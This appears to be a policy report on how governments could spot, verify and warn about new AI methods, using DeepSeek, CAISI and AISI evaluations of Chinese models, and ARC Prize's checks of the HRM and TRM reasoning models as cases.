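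Specialists noticed DeepSeek's work at once. Jack Clark, who had co-written the 2021 proposal for government monitoring of AI, covered the V2 paper in his newsletter, Import AI (2024), and predicted that "Made in China will be a thing for AI models". The chief analyst at SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, thought the paper might be the best of the year. On 27 November, two months before the market fell, ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* called the company "the Chinese AI lab to watch". In *The real DeepSeek revelation*, the journalist Reed Albergotti (2025) recalls that OpenAI's head of global policy told him more than two weeks before the fall that DeepSeek's success was the industry's "Sputnik moment".

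Washington reacted after the fall. Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, grouped the new administration with the surprised investors. Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI* (2025) reports that President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry. The US Navy reportedly banned its members from using the company's apps (Semafor, *US raises DeepSeek security concerns*, 2025). The House of Representatives told its offices they weren't authorised to use DeepSeek, and Italy's privacy regulator opened an investigation. These last measures dealt mostly with the safety of users' data, a reasonable concern but a separate one from what the research meant.

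### A failure of attention

The people whose job was to read AI papers had detected DeepSeek eight months early. They had used public sources, including the V2 paper, the model itself, its prices and interviews in the Chinese press. The government's failure was mainly a lack of attention. *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, infers from the reported use of DeepSeek at the Pentagon that some national security staff knew about the company. It also infers from the surprise of senior policymakers in both administrations that nobody had turned this knowledge into a warning. That seems likely, though any warning would probably have been classified.

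Even China's AI community rarely mentioned DeepSeek before December 2024, according to Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *DeepSeek*. This is hard to reconcile with a price war that had drawn in ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent seven months earlier. Perhaps people in the industry knew DeepSeek as a cheap supplier but didn't think of it as a research leader.

Investors also misinterpreted DeepSeek's training cost. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It stated that this excluded earlier research and experiments. Mok cites unnamed experts who thought the company's investment in chips could have exceeded $1 billion. Investors reacted about a month after DeepSeek published the $5.576 million figure, and Nvidia's shares recovered about 9% the next day. Albergotti called the panic a "mass hallucination", because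 researchers had been making models more efficient since ChatGPT.

Several of the signals that a government might use to find a new AI developer would also have missed DeepSeek. It had no outside investors, so there were no funding rounds to notice. Liang said that the V2 team were mostly recent graduates and doctoral students from Chinese universities, and that none had returned from abroad, so following famous researchers would have failed too. But a hedge fund with 10,000 advanced chips was unusual enough to warrant an inquiry.

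A legal threshold would not have helped. A common estimate of training operations multiplies six by the number of parameters the model uses for each token and by the number of training tokens. V3 used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

This is about a third of the threshold at which the EU now requires developers to notify the Commission.

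R1 was not dangerous in the sense used here. It came out eight months after V2, while the illustrative government needs 13 months even if it notices a sign immediately. If R1 had been dangerous, that government would have been five months late even after reading the V2 paper the day it was released.

Still, DeepSeek was an easy case because it published its methods and built language models, which outsiders could compare with others on familiar tests. Liang said that V2 would have been quite ordinary by American standards and that people were surprised because the company was Chinese. If a foreign group built a different kind of AI, outsiders might have nothing to compare it with. Even with DeepSeek, outsiders could not see the stage that matters most for early warning. The memory-saving technique began with one young researcher's interest in designing an alternative, and a team then spent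 months getting it to work.

### Testing Chinese models after their release

Governments have since become much quicker at examining Chinese models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs the US testing centre, CAISI, to publish evaluations of them, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation on 30 September 2025, 253 days after R1 came out, though the evaluation also covered newer DeepSeek models. In 2026 CAISI took 22 days to assess Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and CAISI and its British counterpart took a week to publish first results on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

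The results usually include an estimate of how many months a model trails the American frontier. To produce one, CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties from the whole table of results and puts ability on a scale where a gain of 400 points means ten times the odds of success. It then looks for the earlier American model with the same ability.

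CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4 Pro's, so it should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the lag had been about two months. CAISI's use of private tests explains much of the difference. V4 Pro was only six percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on a public set of science questions, but 34 points behind on a private CAISI programming test.

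AISI found a smaller gap in cyber capabilities. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro performed similarly to closed models released 4 to 7 months before them, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The upper end of the new range comes from simulated network attacks, which AISI considers weaker evidence because it used fewer of them. AISI also warned that its results don't predict whether future open-weight models will match the large jumps in cyber capability that two American models made in April.

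These estimates can give policymakers too much comfort. When Kimi K3 appeared on 16 July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) observed that estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lead had reassured American officials. Kimi K3 beat the best American models in one ranking of coding ability. But a week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind in hacking. On average, it completed 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. It did finish the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which only four publicly released models had done before.

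A model's score also doesn't show where its abilities came from. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of training on the outputs of an Anthropic model. If he is right, Kimi K3's results are weaker evidence of original research in China than they appear.

More importantly, testing a released model gives no warning of unreleased work. The time between two releases doesn't show how long either developer had been using its model privately. If a Chinese company kept a new kind of system private for a year before releasing it, a week-long test would reveal it a year and a week late. The company might also never release it. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and tested the model on its own servers, which it can do only while Chinese developers keep releasing their weights.

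A lag estimate also wouldn't reveal a competitor taking a different approach. A group working on brain-like AI, for example, might score close to zero on all of these tests for years.

### Sources on earlier work

To learn about research before a release, a government has to combine several incomplete sources.

| Source | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Methods and early results | Secret projects don't publish |
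| Patents | Designs, especially for chips | Usually public only 18 months after filing |
| Funding calls and local subsidies | Which approaches officials want to support | Ambitions are much more common than results |
| Company filings | Revenue, research spending and shareholders | Private companies disclose little |
| Talks and interviews | Plans, disagreements and changes of direction | Speakers choose what to disclose |
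| Joint research | What foreign colleagues find promising | Political tension reduces it |
| Intelligence collection | Work that nobody has published | Costly, and aimed mostly at other subjects |

Chinese researchers publish much of their best AI work in English, so an official who reads no Chinese can still follow a good deal of the science. Strategy is harder to follow. In his July 2024 interview, Liang explained that DeepSeek was studying new model structures because it wanted to build general AI with limited resources. A monitoring team should look for statements like this. ChinaTalk's English version of the interview came out four months later. Machine translation can now remove most of that delay, but someone still has to know which of thousands of interviews to read.

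Patents are even slower. An 18-month wait would use up three-quarters of the illustrative 24-month warning time. Patents are more useful for detecting new hardware, which takes years to develop.

The Cipher Brief argues that analysts could have found DeepSeek by following local policy. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, offered developers up to 250 million yuan a year (about $34 million) in vouchers for computing power. This is easier to say in hindsight, because Hangzhou is also home to Alibaba and many start-ups. The vouchers would have given analysts a reason to study the city, but no particular reason to pick out DeepSeek.

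Company filings are valuable where they exist. After Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) could report that the company's revenue was $105 million in 2025 and had doubled every year since 2022. DeepSeek, which had no plans to raise outside money, had no such filing.

Intelligence agencies are the only bodies on this list that can look for a method nobody has disclosed. The Cipher Brief says that American agencies still concentrate on traditional threats, and that their experts must go through onerous procedures before talking to American companies about technology. It proposes a larger centre for economic and technological intelligence. Better access to industry would probably be a cheaper improvement, because analysts need to know what is normal in AI research to recognise something unusual.

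A secret state programme would be hard to rule out. Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* (2026) that countries unwilling to open military data centres to inspectors may also refuse access to classified research, whether or not they have anything to hide. He suggests that recruiting top researchers into such a programme might attract notice, because few people can advance the frontier. But DeepSeek's experience suggests that a government might avoid notice by hiring bright 25-year-olds unknown abroad.

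### Chinese support for other approaches

The Chinese state has backed alternatives to language models for years. Its 2017 national AI plan set a goal of major breakthroughs in brain-inspired intelligence by 2030. In March 2025, the government's annual work report named embodied AI, which learns and acts through a physical body such as a robot, among the industries of the future.

*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025), by William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University's CSET, describes prominent Chinese scientists who doubt that language models alone can lead to general intelligence. It also describes state support for research on other approaches. A second CSET study from the same year examines Wuhan, where local authorities and institutes are promoting embodied AI that learns from the real world. Since 2020, the state-backed Institute for General Artificial Intelligence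 in Beijing has worked on systems that learn many tasks from little data. Its founder, Zhu Songchun, moved to Beijing from the University of California, Los Angeles.

This support is a good reason to monitor the institutes that receive it, but it isn't evidence that their methods work. "Embodied AI" is also a broad label. Much of the money goes to robot makers, and many of their robots rely on models closely related to language models.

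SpikingBrain, published by a group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in September 2025, is a brain-inspired project that overlaps with the existing paradigm. It imitates the brief pulses of brain cells, but the group built it by converting an existing language model and training it further on Chinese-made chips. The group reported that it began answering very long prompts more than 100 times faster than a conventional model. A search limited to replacements for language models could have missed the project, and a count of only Nvidia chips would have missed the training run.

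A government could use the public funding documents to list perhaps 30 institutes and pay a few specialists who read Chinese to follow their papers and talks. That would cost far less than a testing institute.

### Countries that rely on allies

Most governments have no large testing institute and few analysts who read AI papers in Chinese. They depend on what larger allies tell them, which lengthens their response time. Suppose an ally takes 6 months to notice a sign and 4 to verify it, then spends 3 months deciding what it may share. If both countries need 9 months to decide and act, the ally would respond in 19 months and the smaller country in 22. With 24 months of warning, the smaller country would have only 2 to spare.

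The ally may also decide not to share, as the brief dispute over British access to American models showed. A country smaller than Britain would have less to bargain with.

Any country can test another country's open-weight models. AISI estimated that one run of its long simulated attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at advertised prices, compared with about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Designing the attack is the expensive part, so a shared library of tests would help small countries more than a shared report. Small countries could also specialise and share what they learn. Singapore, for instance, has officials who read Chinese and could follow Chinese research, while a country with a strong neuromorphic research group could follow that field.

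### Sharing a warning or hiding a lead

Some governments already have ways to share information about AI. In November 2024, ten members, including the US, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, launched a network of national institutes. The members have run joint tests, and the British and American assessment of Kimi K3 shows that two institutes can work together quickly. But China doesn't belong to the network, and members can test a model together only after someone has made it available.

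In September 2026 the US and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could save time if a system escaped its developer's control. It is less likely to reveal a new paradigm, because a method that works as intended causes no incident to report.

A country that is ahead in AI has strong reasons to keep quiet about a new method. Suppose its rivals would need 18 months to find the method independently, but only 6 if they knew that it worked and roughly where to look. Even a vague warning could then shorten the country's lead by a year. The country would also worry that rivals might use any dialogue to find out what it knows.

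Liang's openness in 2024 is poor evidence of what a Chinese company that led in AI would do. He said that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing and gained respect. That reasoning makes sense for a company trying to catch up. Albergotti asked why a company that overtook everyone would give away a secret worth billions. Governments have even more reason to ask this about a method with military uses.

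Countries are most likely to share information that helps with defence. If a new system finds flaws in widely used software, its owner may want other countries to fix them, since attacks spread across borders. The owner could report the flaws without explaining how it found them. Those countries would learn that somebody had a new capability, but they would still have to work out whether it came from a better language model or from something else.

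## Testing whether a claimed breakthrough is real

Most methods that a monitoring team flags will turn out to be ordinary, so the team has to consider the base rate, the share of claimed breakthroughs that are real. Suppose, for illustration, that people announce 1,000 AI breakthroughs a year and one is real. Suppose also that a quick screen catches 90% of real breakthroughs and passes 5% of false ones, while a longer laboratory test also catches 90% of real breakthroughs but passes only 2% of false ones.

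| Stage | Real claims remaining | False claims remaining | Chance that a remaining claim is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 1 | 999 | 0.1% |
| After the screen | 0.9 | About 50 | 1.8% |
| After the laboratory test | 0.81 | About 1 | 45% |

A claim that has passed both stages is still slightly more likely to be false than real. A minister told that a government laboratory had confirmed a breakthrough would probably assume much better odds. The team also has a 19% chance (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) of rejecting a real breakthrough. If one real breakthrough appeared every year, the team would have about a 65% chance of missing at least one within five years.

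Stricter tests would reduce false alarms but miss more real breakthroughs. Governments may do better to keep rejected claims on file and re-examine them if an unconnected group gets the same result. If each check has a 19% risk of missing a real breakthrough, a second, independent check would cut the overall risk to under 4%, though it would add work and some false alarms.

The arithmetic holds only if the two stages make unrelated mistakes. If both used the same benchmark, a model trained on the answers would pass both. Suppose overlaps like this caused the laboratory test to pass 20% of the false claims that got through the screen. There would then be ten false alarms a year, and a claim that passed both stages would have only a 7.5% chance of being real.

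### What to check

A good laboratory test therefore needs several checks that are unlikely to go wrong for the same reason.

1. Reproduce the result, first with the developers' trained model and then by training it again from scratch.
2. Look for test questions, or close copies of them, in the training data.
3. Remove the method's components one at a time and measure how far the score falls. Researchers call this an ablation.
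4. Compare the method with an ordinary model of the same size, after tuning the ordinary model just as carefully.
5. Repeat the comparison at several sizes.
6. Try tasks unrelated to the ones the developers chose.

The first two tests need few resources and will rule out many claims. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, treats a score as verified only if it comes from hidden puzzles, which developers can't have trained on.

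Hidden questions are less protection than they used to be. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report giving Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think an ARC puzzle as a grid of plain numbers. Their prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but the model's reasoning used ARC's own mapping of numbers to colours. They concluded that its training had included a lot of ARC data, though they couldn't tell whether this was deliberate or how much it helped. A model that has seen enough public puzzles can do well on hidden ones that resemble them. Testers should therefore write some questions of a kind that didn't exist when the developers collected their data.

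### Why one size is not enough

A new method may beat the old one in a small experiment and lose at the scale that matters. Suppose that each method's error falls steadily as training uses more computing power, C:

old method: error = C^(−0.05)

new method: error = 0.8 × C^(−0.04)

At C = 1, the new method makes 20% fewer errors than the old one, but its error rate falls more slowly as C grows. The two error rates are equal when C^0.01 = 1/0.8 = 1.25, so C = 1.25^100, or about 5 billion. If one unit of C is 10¹⁶ operations, the new method loses its lead at about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, somewhat more than it took to train GPT-4.

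| Training operations | Old method's error | New method's error | New method compared with old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.000 | 0.800 | 20% lower |
| 10²⁰ | 0.631 | 0.553 | 12% lower |
| 10²⁴ | 0.398 | 0.383 | 4% lower |
| 10²⁶ | 0.316 | 0.318 | 1% higher |

A test at 10¹⁶ operations alone would suggest a major advance, while a few larger runs would show the lead shrinking.

The opposite mistake, dismissing a method that would win at scale, is more worrying for a government. Suppose instead that the new method's error is 1.2 × C^(−0.07). At C = 1 it makes 20% more errors than the old method, so a screen based only on record scores would discard it. The two methods are equal at about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly twice what all the experiments in the transformer paper used. By 10²⁵ operations the new method makes 21% fewer errors, and the old one would need about 100 times as much computing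 power to match it. The transformer's advantage over its predecessor grew with scale in much the same way.

In runs at 10¹⁶, 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations, the new method's disadvantage would already shrink from 20% to 15% to 9%. At full speed, an H100 chip could finish the largest run in under 17 minutes, so the testers could easily repeat each one several times.

They should do so because small errors in the slopes can greatly change where the methods are predicted to cross. In the example where the new method loses its lead, the exponents differ by 0.01. If the true difference were 0.012, the methods would cross near 10²⁴ operations, and if it were 0.008, near 10²⁸. Measurements that looked almost the same could therefore give predictions that differ by a factor of about 10,000. A report to ministers should give a range, or just state whether the gap is narrowing.

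### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

ARC Prize ran most of these checks on a small model that many people briefly took for a breakthrough. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), Guan Wang and colleagues at the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence presented HRM, a network with 27 million parameters. They modelled it on how the brain processes information at different speeds and offered it as an alternative to models that reason in words. Posts about it on X drew over 4 million views.

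Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. HRM produces a draft answer and a score for whether to stop. If the score is too low, the draft goes back in for another round. Within each round, a slow "planner" module and a fast "worker" module take turns updating the model's internal state.

Wang and colleagues reported that HRM scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, the original version of the benchmark. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a score of 32% on the hidden puzzles. ARC Prize considered the drop rather large but not a sign that HRM had memorised the public set, which it would have expected to produce a score of 10% or less. There were only 100 hidden puzzles, so chance alone could plausibly have moved the score by nine points either way. HRM scored 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, or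 two or three puzzles out of 120. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the harder version, explains that scores below 5% generally don't mean much.

ARC Prize roughly reproduced HRM's main result, then changed the model's parts one at a time.

| Change | Effect on the ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|
| Replace the planner and worker with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Falls by about 5 points at most, with no tuning of the transformer |
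| Allow two rounds of drafting instead of one | Rises by 13 points |
| Allow eight rounds instead of one | Doubles |
| Train only on the puzzles in the evaluation, without the other 560 | Falls from 41% to 31% |
| Make 300 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Hardly changes |

The brain-inspired design that attracted attention therefore contributed little. Most of the gain came from repeated drafting, which the paper hardly discussed and which resembles an earlier design, the Universal Transformer. The small advantage over the ordinary transformer may have come partly from extra computation, because ARC Prize matched the two models' parameter counts but not their computing power.

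ARC Prize also found that HRM doesn't receive a puzzle's example pairs when it answers. It receives only the new grid and a code identifying the puzzle, and it must have learned what that code means in training. HRM had trained on the example pairs of all 400 evaluation puzzles, though not on the test answers. This is legitimate, but it means that HRM can't attempt a puzzle whose code wasn't in its training data. Trying it on an unrelated task would mean training it again.

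### The Tiny Recursive Model

Four months after the HRM paper, *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) presented a simpler design from Samsung's laboratory in Montreal. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) replaces HRM's two networks with a single two-layer network of only 7 million parameters. It alternates between improving its internal calculations and improving its draft answer.

| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1, claimed | ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize's result | ARC-AGI-2, claimed | ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize's result |
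|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 41% | 32% | 5% | 2% |
| TRM | 7 million | 45% | 40% | 8% | 6.2% |

Others have since approximately reproduced TRM's results. In *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), Ronan McGovern trained a version for 48 hours on four H100s and got about 10% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. After further training within the limits of ARC Prize's competition, it scored 6.67% on hidden puzzles.

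ARC Prize published the model it had trained for its check, so outsiders could examine it. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) found that the model reached 40% by answering 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle and taking a vote. With one attempt it scored 29.25%. The vote makes the model use more compute than its size suggests, and *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a recursive model with few parameters doesn't necessarily need little compute to run. Roye-Azar and colleagues also found that the model scored zero when given the wrong identifying codes. It had nearly all of its final accuracy after the first step of recursion, so there was little sign of long chains of reasoning.

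TRM also shows that removing a model's components to see which ones matter can mislead. ARC Prize's tests suggested that the recursion inside each of HRM's rounds was nearly useless. Jolicoeur-Martineau kept the recursion but changed the training, so that the network learned from a whole cycle of recursion instead of only the last steps. On a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles, this raised TRM's accuracy from 56.5% to 87.4%. HRM's recursion had been poorly trained, so testing HRM couldn't show how well recursion might work with better training.

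Researchers are still arguing about which parts of TRM matter. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that merging its internal working and its draft answer into a single state reduced Sudoku accuracy to 71.9%. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) reports that a single state works better than two when some parts of it change slowly. A failed ablation is therefore good evidence about the implementation tested, but much weaker evidence about the underlying idea.

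The Sudoku test in the same work is a good example of a fair comparison. Glass and colleagues first improved the training of the older TRM, which raised its score from the published 87.4% to 88.3%, and then compared their own model with the improved version. Their model led by 3.8 points, but would have led by 4.7 against the published score. On ARC-AGI, however, they compared their model only with published results, so their 5.4-point lead on ARC-AGI-1 is less convincing.

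These results are weak evidence about larger versions. A four-layer TRM, with recursion reduced to compensate, did worse at Sudoku than the two-layer version, but it was trained on only 1,000 different puzzles. With so little data, a larger network may do worse because it memorises more.

Sapient Intelligence has since moved on to language. In May 2026 it announced HRM-Text, a model with a billion parameters, and cited an independent check in which the model scored 60.7% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The company says it trained the model on about 40 billion tokens, compared with the 4 to 36 trillion it gives for other models. This would be an important result if it came from the architecture, but carefully chosen text could account for much of the gain. To separate the two, a testing team could train an ordinary transformer of the same size on the same text. This would take about 2.4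 × 10²⁰ operations, or about eight hours on eight H100s at full speed. Repeating the comparison at two smaller sizes would then show whether any advantage grows or shrinks as the models get larger.

### One model, two scores

The software around a model can change its benchmark score as much as a new architecture would. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports that the same model scored 62.7% with one set of software and 99.9% with another.

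ARC Prize's standard software lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The alternative uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and to summarise a long game instead of dropping the early part. With this software, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

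In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when the company turned on these two features. With the standard software, the model had to work out each game from scratch at every move. OpenAI had an interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize's later results support the explanation.

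People who compared scores across the two kinds of software overstated the progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard software. Astra scored 62.7% with that software. That is still a very large improvement, and ARC Prize called it a noticeable step in capability but declined to call Astra artificial general intelligence.

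A monitoring team should still take the software seriously. Several weeks before Astra's release, three teams on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* reported scores of 99% or more on the public games. Their agents wrote down the rules of each game as a program or a set of hypotheses and checked them against what had happened so far. ARC Prize hasn't verified these scores, but the design matters because a language model that builds and tests a separate world model is a hybrid.

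A testing team should change the model and the software around it separately. To find out whether a new architecture is better, the team should use the same software for the new model and the one it is compared with. To find out whether a system is dangerous, the team should use the best software it can find or build, since an attacker would do the same.

### A real advance may be harmless

Passing all six checks would show that a method works, but not that anyone could do serious harm with it. TRM is a real advance in solving certain puzzles with a small network, and there is no need to restrict access to it. A program for designing pathogens could be dangerous even if it used an old method.

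Testers also need to check whether the method makes serious misuse, loss of control or automated AI research more likely. For cyber misuse, they could train a system with the method to find known flaws in old software on an isolated network, then see whether it finds others. For biology, they could use harmless design problems that need similar skills, to avoid creating a dangerous design. For AI research, they could give the system experiments with known outcomes and measure how many hours of skilled work it saves. A small system that fails all these tests may pass them when it is larger, so testers need to consider the results together with the measurements at several sizes.

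Suppose the old method first became dangerous at 10²⁷ training operations. In the example where the new method starts badly, it would reach the same error at about 10²⁵. At 40% of an H100's full speed and $2 per chip-hour, the computing would cost about $14 million instead of $1.4 billion. Many more organisations could afford that, so a government would want to know about the drop in cost even if the new method could do nothing the old one couldn't. The estimate would be rough, because a lower error doesn't guarantee any particular dangerous ability.

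### Staff and computing power

Checking small models is cheap when the developers publish their code. ARC Prize's two scored runs of HRM cost $349.50 in total, and retraining TRM took 20 to 30 hours for each of the benchmark's two versions on a server with eight H100s. Checking a frontier model costs far more. ARC Prize reports 12 runs of Astra on the hidden games, at six reasoning settings with each of the two kinds of software, which cost about $359,000 in total.

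Staffing is probably the main constraint on testing small models. In the illustrative year, about 51 claims would reach the laboratory test. If each test took two researchers six weeks, the team would need about 13 researchers. They would need experience training models from scratch, which is a different skill from questioning a finished model. Some would also need to know biology or computer security.

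This work needs little computing power. If each claim needed 30 training runs of 10²⁰ operations, two servers with eight H100s each could test all 51 claims in a year at 40% of full speed. A single run of 10²³ operations for the most promising method would cost about $140,000 in rented chips. But a direct test at 10²⁵ operations would cost more than the American testing centre's annual budget, so such a team could not observe a crossing at 5 × 10²⁵ and would have to extrapolate or ask a frontier developer for help.

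ARC Prize has had to limit what it checks. It verifies selected small systems only if they are open source, cost less than $10,000 to run and finish within 12 hours. It made an exception for HRM, which took longer on ARC-AGI-2. It leaves most self-reported scores on its community leaderboard unchecked "except in extraordinary cases", and asks readers to examine them. A government team couldn't exclude secret or expensive systems so easily, because those might be the ones it most needed to test.

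### How verification can make things worse

Other researchers may learn from a careful check exactly what to improve. Jolicoeur-Martineau's paper begins with ARC Prize's finding that repeated drafting mattered much more to HRM's performance than the recursion inside each round. She then improved the recursion and built a better model with about a quarter of the parameters. She might have done this anyway, since she also found faults in HRM's mathematics, but ARC Prize saved her some of the work. This was a success for ARC Prize, whose stated mission is to promote open progress. If the method had been dangerous, the same four months could have used up most of the warning time.

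An institute might therefore want to keep its confirmations secret. But if it published every claim it had disproved and said nothing about the others, readers could infer which claims were promising. It would do better to delay all its results by the same period, or to publish only a random sample of the disproved claims.

Secrecy also makes claims harder to check. ARC Prize had released the trained TRM model, which let Roye-Azar and colleagues find out how much TRM depends on its identifying codes. A sensible compromise would be to publish checks of small, harmless systems, but stop publishing about a method once its advantage seems to grow with model size or it does well on a test of dangerous capabilities. A few outside specialists could still review the work in confidence.

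Scaling up carries the most serious risk, because the testers could build the first dangerous version. Before starting, they should decide how large a model they are willing to train, and they should test each size for dangerous abilities before moving to the next. They should keep the machines off the internet and let very few people copy the trained models. If the small runs already suggest that a large system would be dangerous, the team has enough evidence to justify a warning and no good reason to build the larger system.

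Tests also become less reliable with repeated use, because testing a model on a company's servers means sending the company the questions. This is why ARC Prize calls its most-used hidden set of questions only "semi-private" and keeps a separate private set. A government should reserve some questions for the few claims that pass every other check, and run them on its own machines whenever it can get a copy of the model.

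## Turning a detection into a warning and a decision

A verified result is useful only if somebody with authority believes it and acts on it. The best-known study of how this can fail is Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), about the Japanese attack on the American fleet in Hawaii in December 1941.

### Having a signal and recognising it

American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages throughout 1941. In September, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which ships were in each. The Americans had translated the message by 9 October, but Japan was collecting information about ships in many ports, and nobody forwarded this request to the commanders in Hawaii.

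Wohlstetter called evidence that points to a particular danger a signal, and irrelevant or misleading evidence noise. She argued that the Americans had plenty of signals but couldn't pick them out, partly because there was so much noise and partly because most officers expected Japan to attack Southeast Asia. After the attack, the same signals looked obvious.

The warnings that did go out were vague. On 27 November, Washington told the army commander in Hawaii that hostile action was possible at any moment. He took this to mean sabotage and parked his aircraft close together to make them easier to guard, which left them more vulnerable to bombing. He reported what he had done, and nobody in Washington corrected him.

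A warning that a new AI method "could pose serious risks" might go wrong in the same way. The sender should name the method and the people working on it, estimate how likely it is to become dangerous and how soon, and ask for a specific decision by a specific date. Then the sender should check what the recipient did.

Later researchers identified different main problems. Richard Betts argued in 1978 that the worst mistakes usually come from the leaders who receive intelligence, and less often from the people who collect or analyse it. Erik Dahl, in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), found that leaders act on precise warnings if they already take the threat seriously, and seldom act on general ones. Early evidence about a new AI paradigm will rarely be precise, so leaders may not act on it. But officials can brief ministers about the possibility of a new paradigm before they have a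 specific method to warn about.

False alarms make it harder to act on a real warning. About an hour before the bombing began at Pearl Harbor, an American destroyer reported firing on a submarine near the harbour entrance. The fleet's commander waited for confirmation because he had received so many false reports of submarines. In the spring of 1973, Israel partly mobilised for an Egyptian attack that didn't come. The head of its military intelligence had judged war unlikely, so the false alarm increased people's confidence in him. He judged war unlikely again shortly before Egypt and Syria attacked that October.

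Suppose that each false alarm makes a minister 10% less likely to act on the next warning. With one false alarm a year, roughly what the illustrative two-stage testing programme would produce, the minister would be only 59% as likely to act after five years as at the start. With ten a year, the minister would be only 35% as likely to act after one year. Stating a probability with each warning should reduce this effect, because a minister who was told that a claim had a 45% chance of being real has less reason to feel misled if it turns out to be false.

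### A university spin-off with a new method

Suppose that in December 2026 a government analyst reads a paper from a 12-person university spin-off about a neural network that is not a language model. A public laboratory reproduces the result, finds that the method's advantage grows as the network gets larger, and notices that even a small version is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The firm has a few hundred rented chips and no product, and it plans to publish its trained model in six months.

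| | UK | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the analyst would tell | AISI, its parent department and the intelligence agencies | The European Commission's AI Office, or a member of its scientific panel | The testing centre, CAISI, the intelligence agencies or the new Super Intelligence Force |
| Who can get information from the firm | AISI can ask but can't insist | The AI Office can insist if the firm provides a general-purpose model | CAISI can ask; other agencies can sometimes insist |
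| Who can restrict the method | Ministers, through investment and export controls | The Commission, if the model is general-purpose and on the market | The Commerce Department, through export controls |

In Britain the case would probably start well. AISI is part of the government department responsible for technology, so its staff could reach a minister within days. The founders might also welcome free testing.

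If the founders refused, officials would have to look for an existing law that applied. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can examine deals in which somebody gains control of a sensitive firm or technology, demand information and impose conditions. The first review can take 30 working days and a full assessment another 75, or 21 weeks in total. Because the Act requires a deal, ministers could use it if the spin-off were selling a large stake to an investor, but might not be able to if the firm already had enough money. Export controls are another option, but they generally exempt information that is already public.

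### The EU's qualified alert

The EU has a formal procedure for this kind of warning. Article 90 of the *EU AI Act* lets a panel of independent scientists send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. A model meets those conditions if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models.

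The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the voting rules, and the whole procedure works as follows.

1. Any member of the panel can start preparing an alert. It must describe the facts, give reasons and name a contact at the firm.
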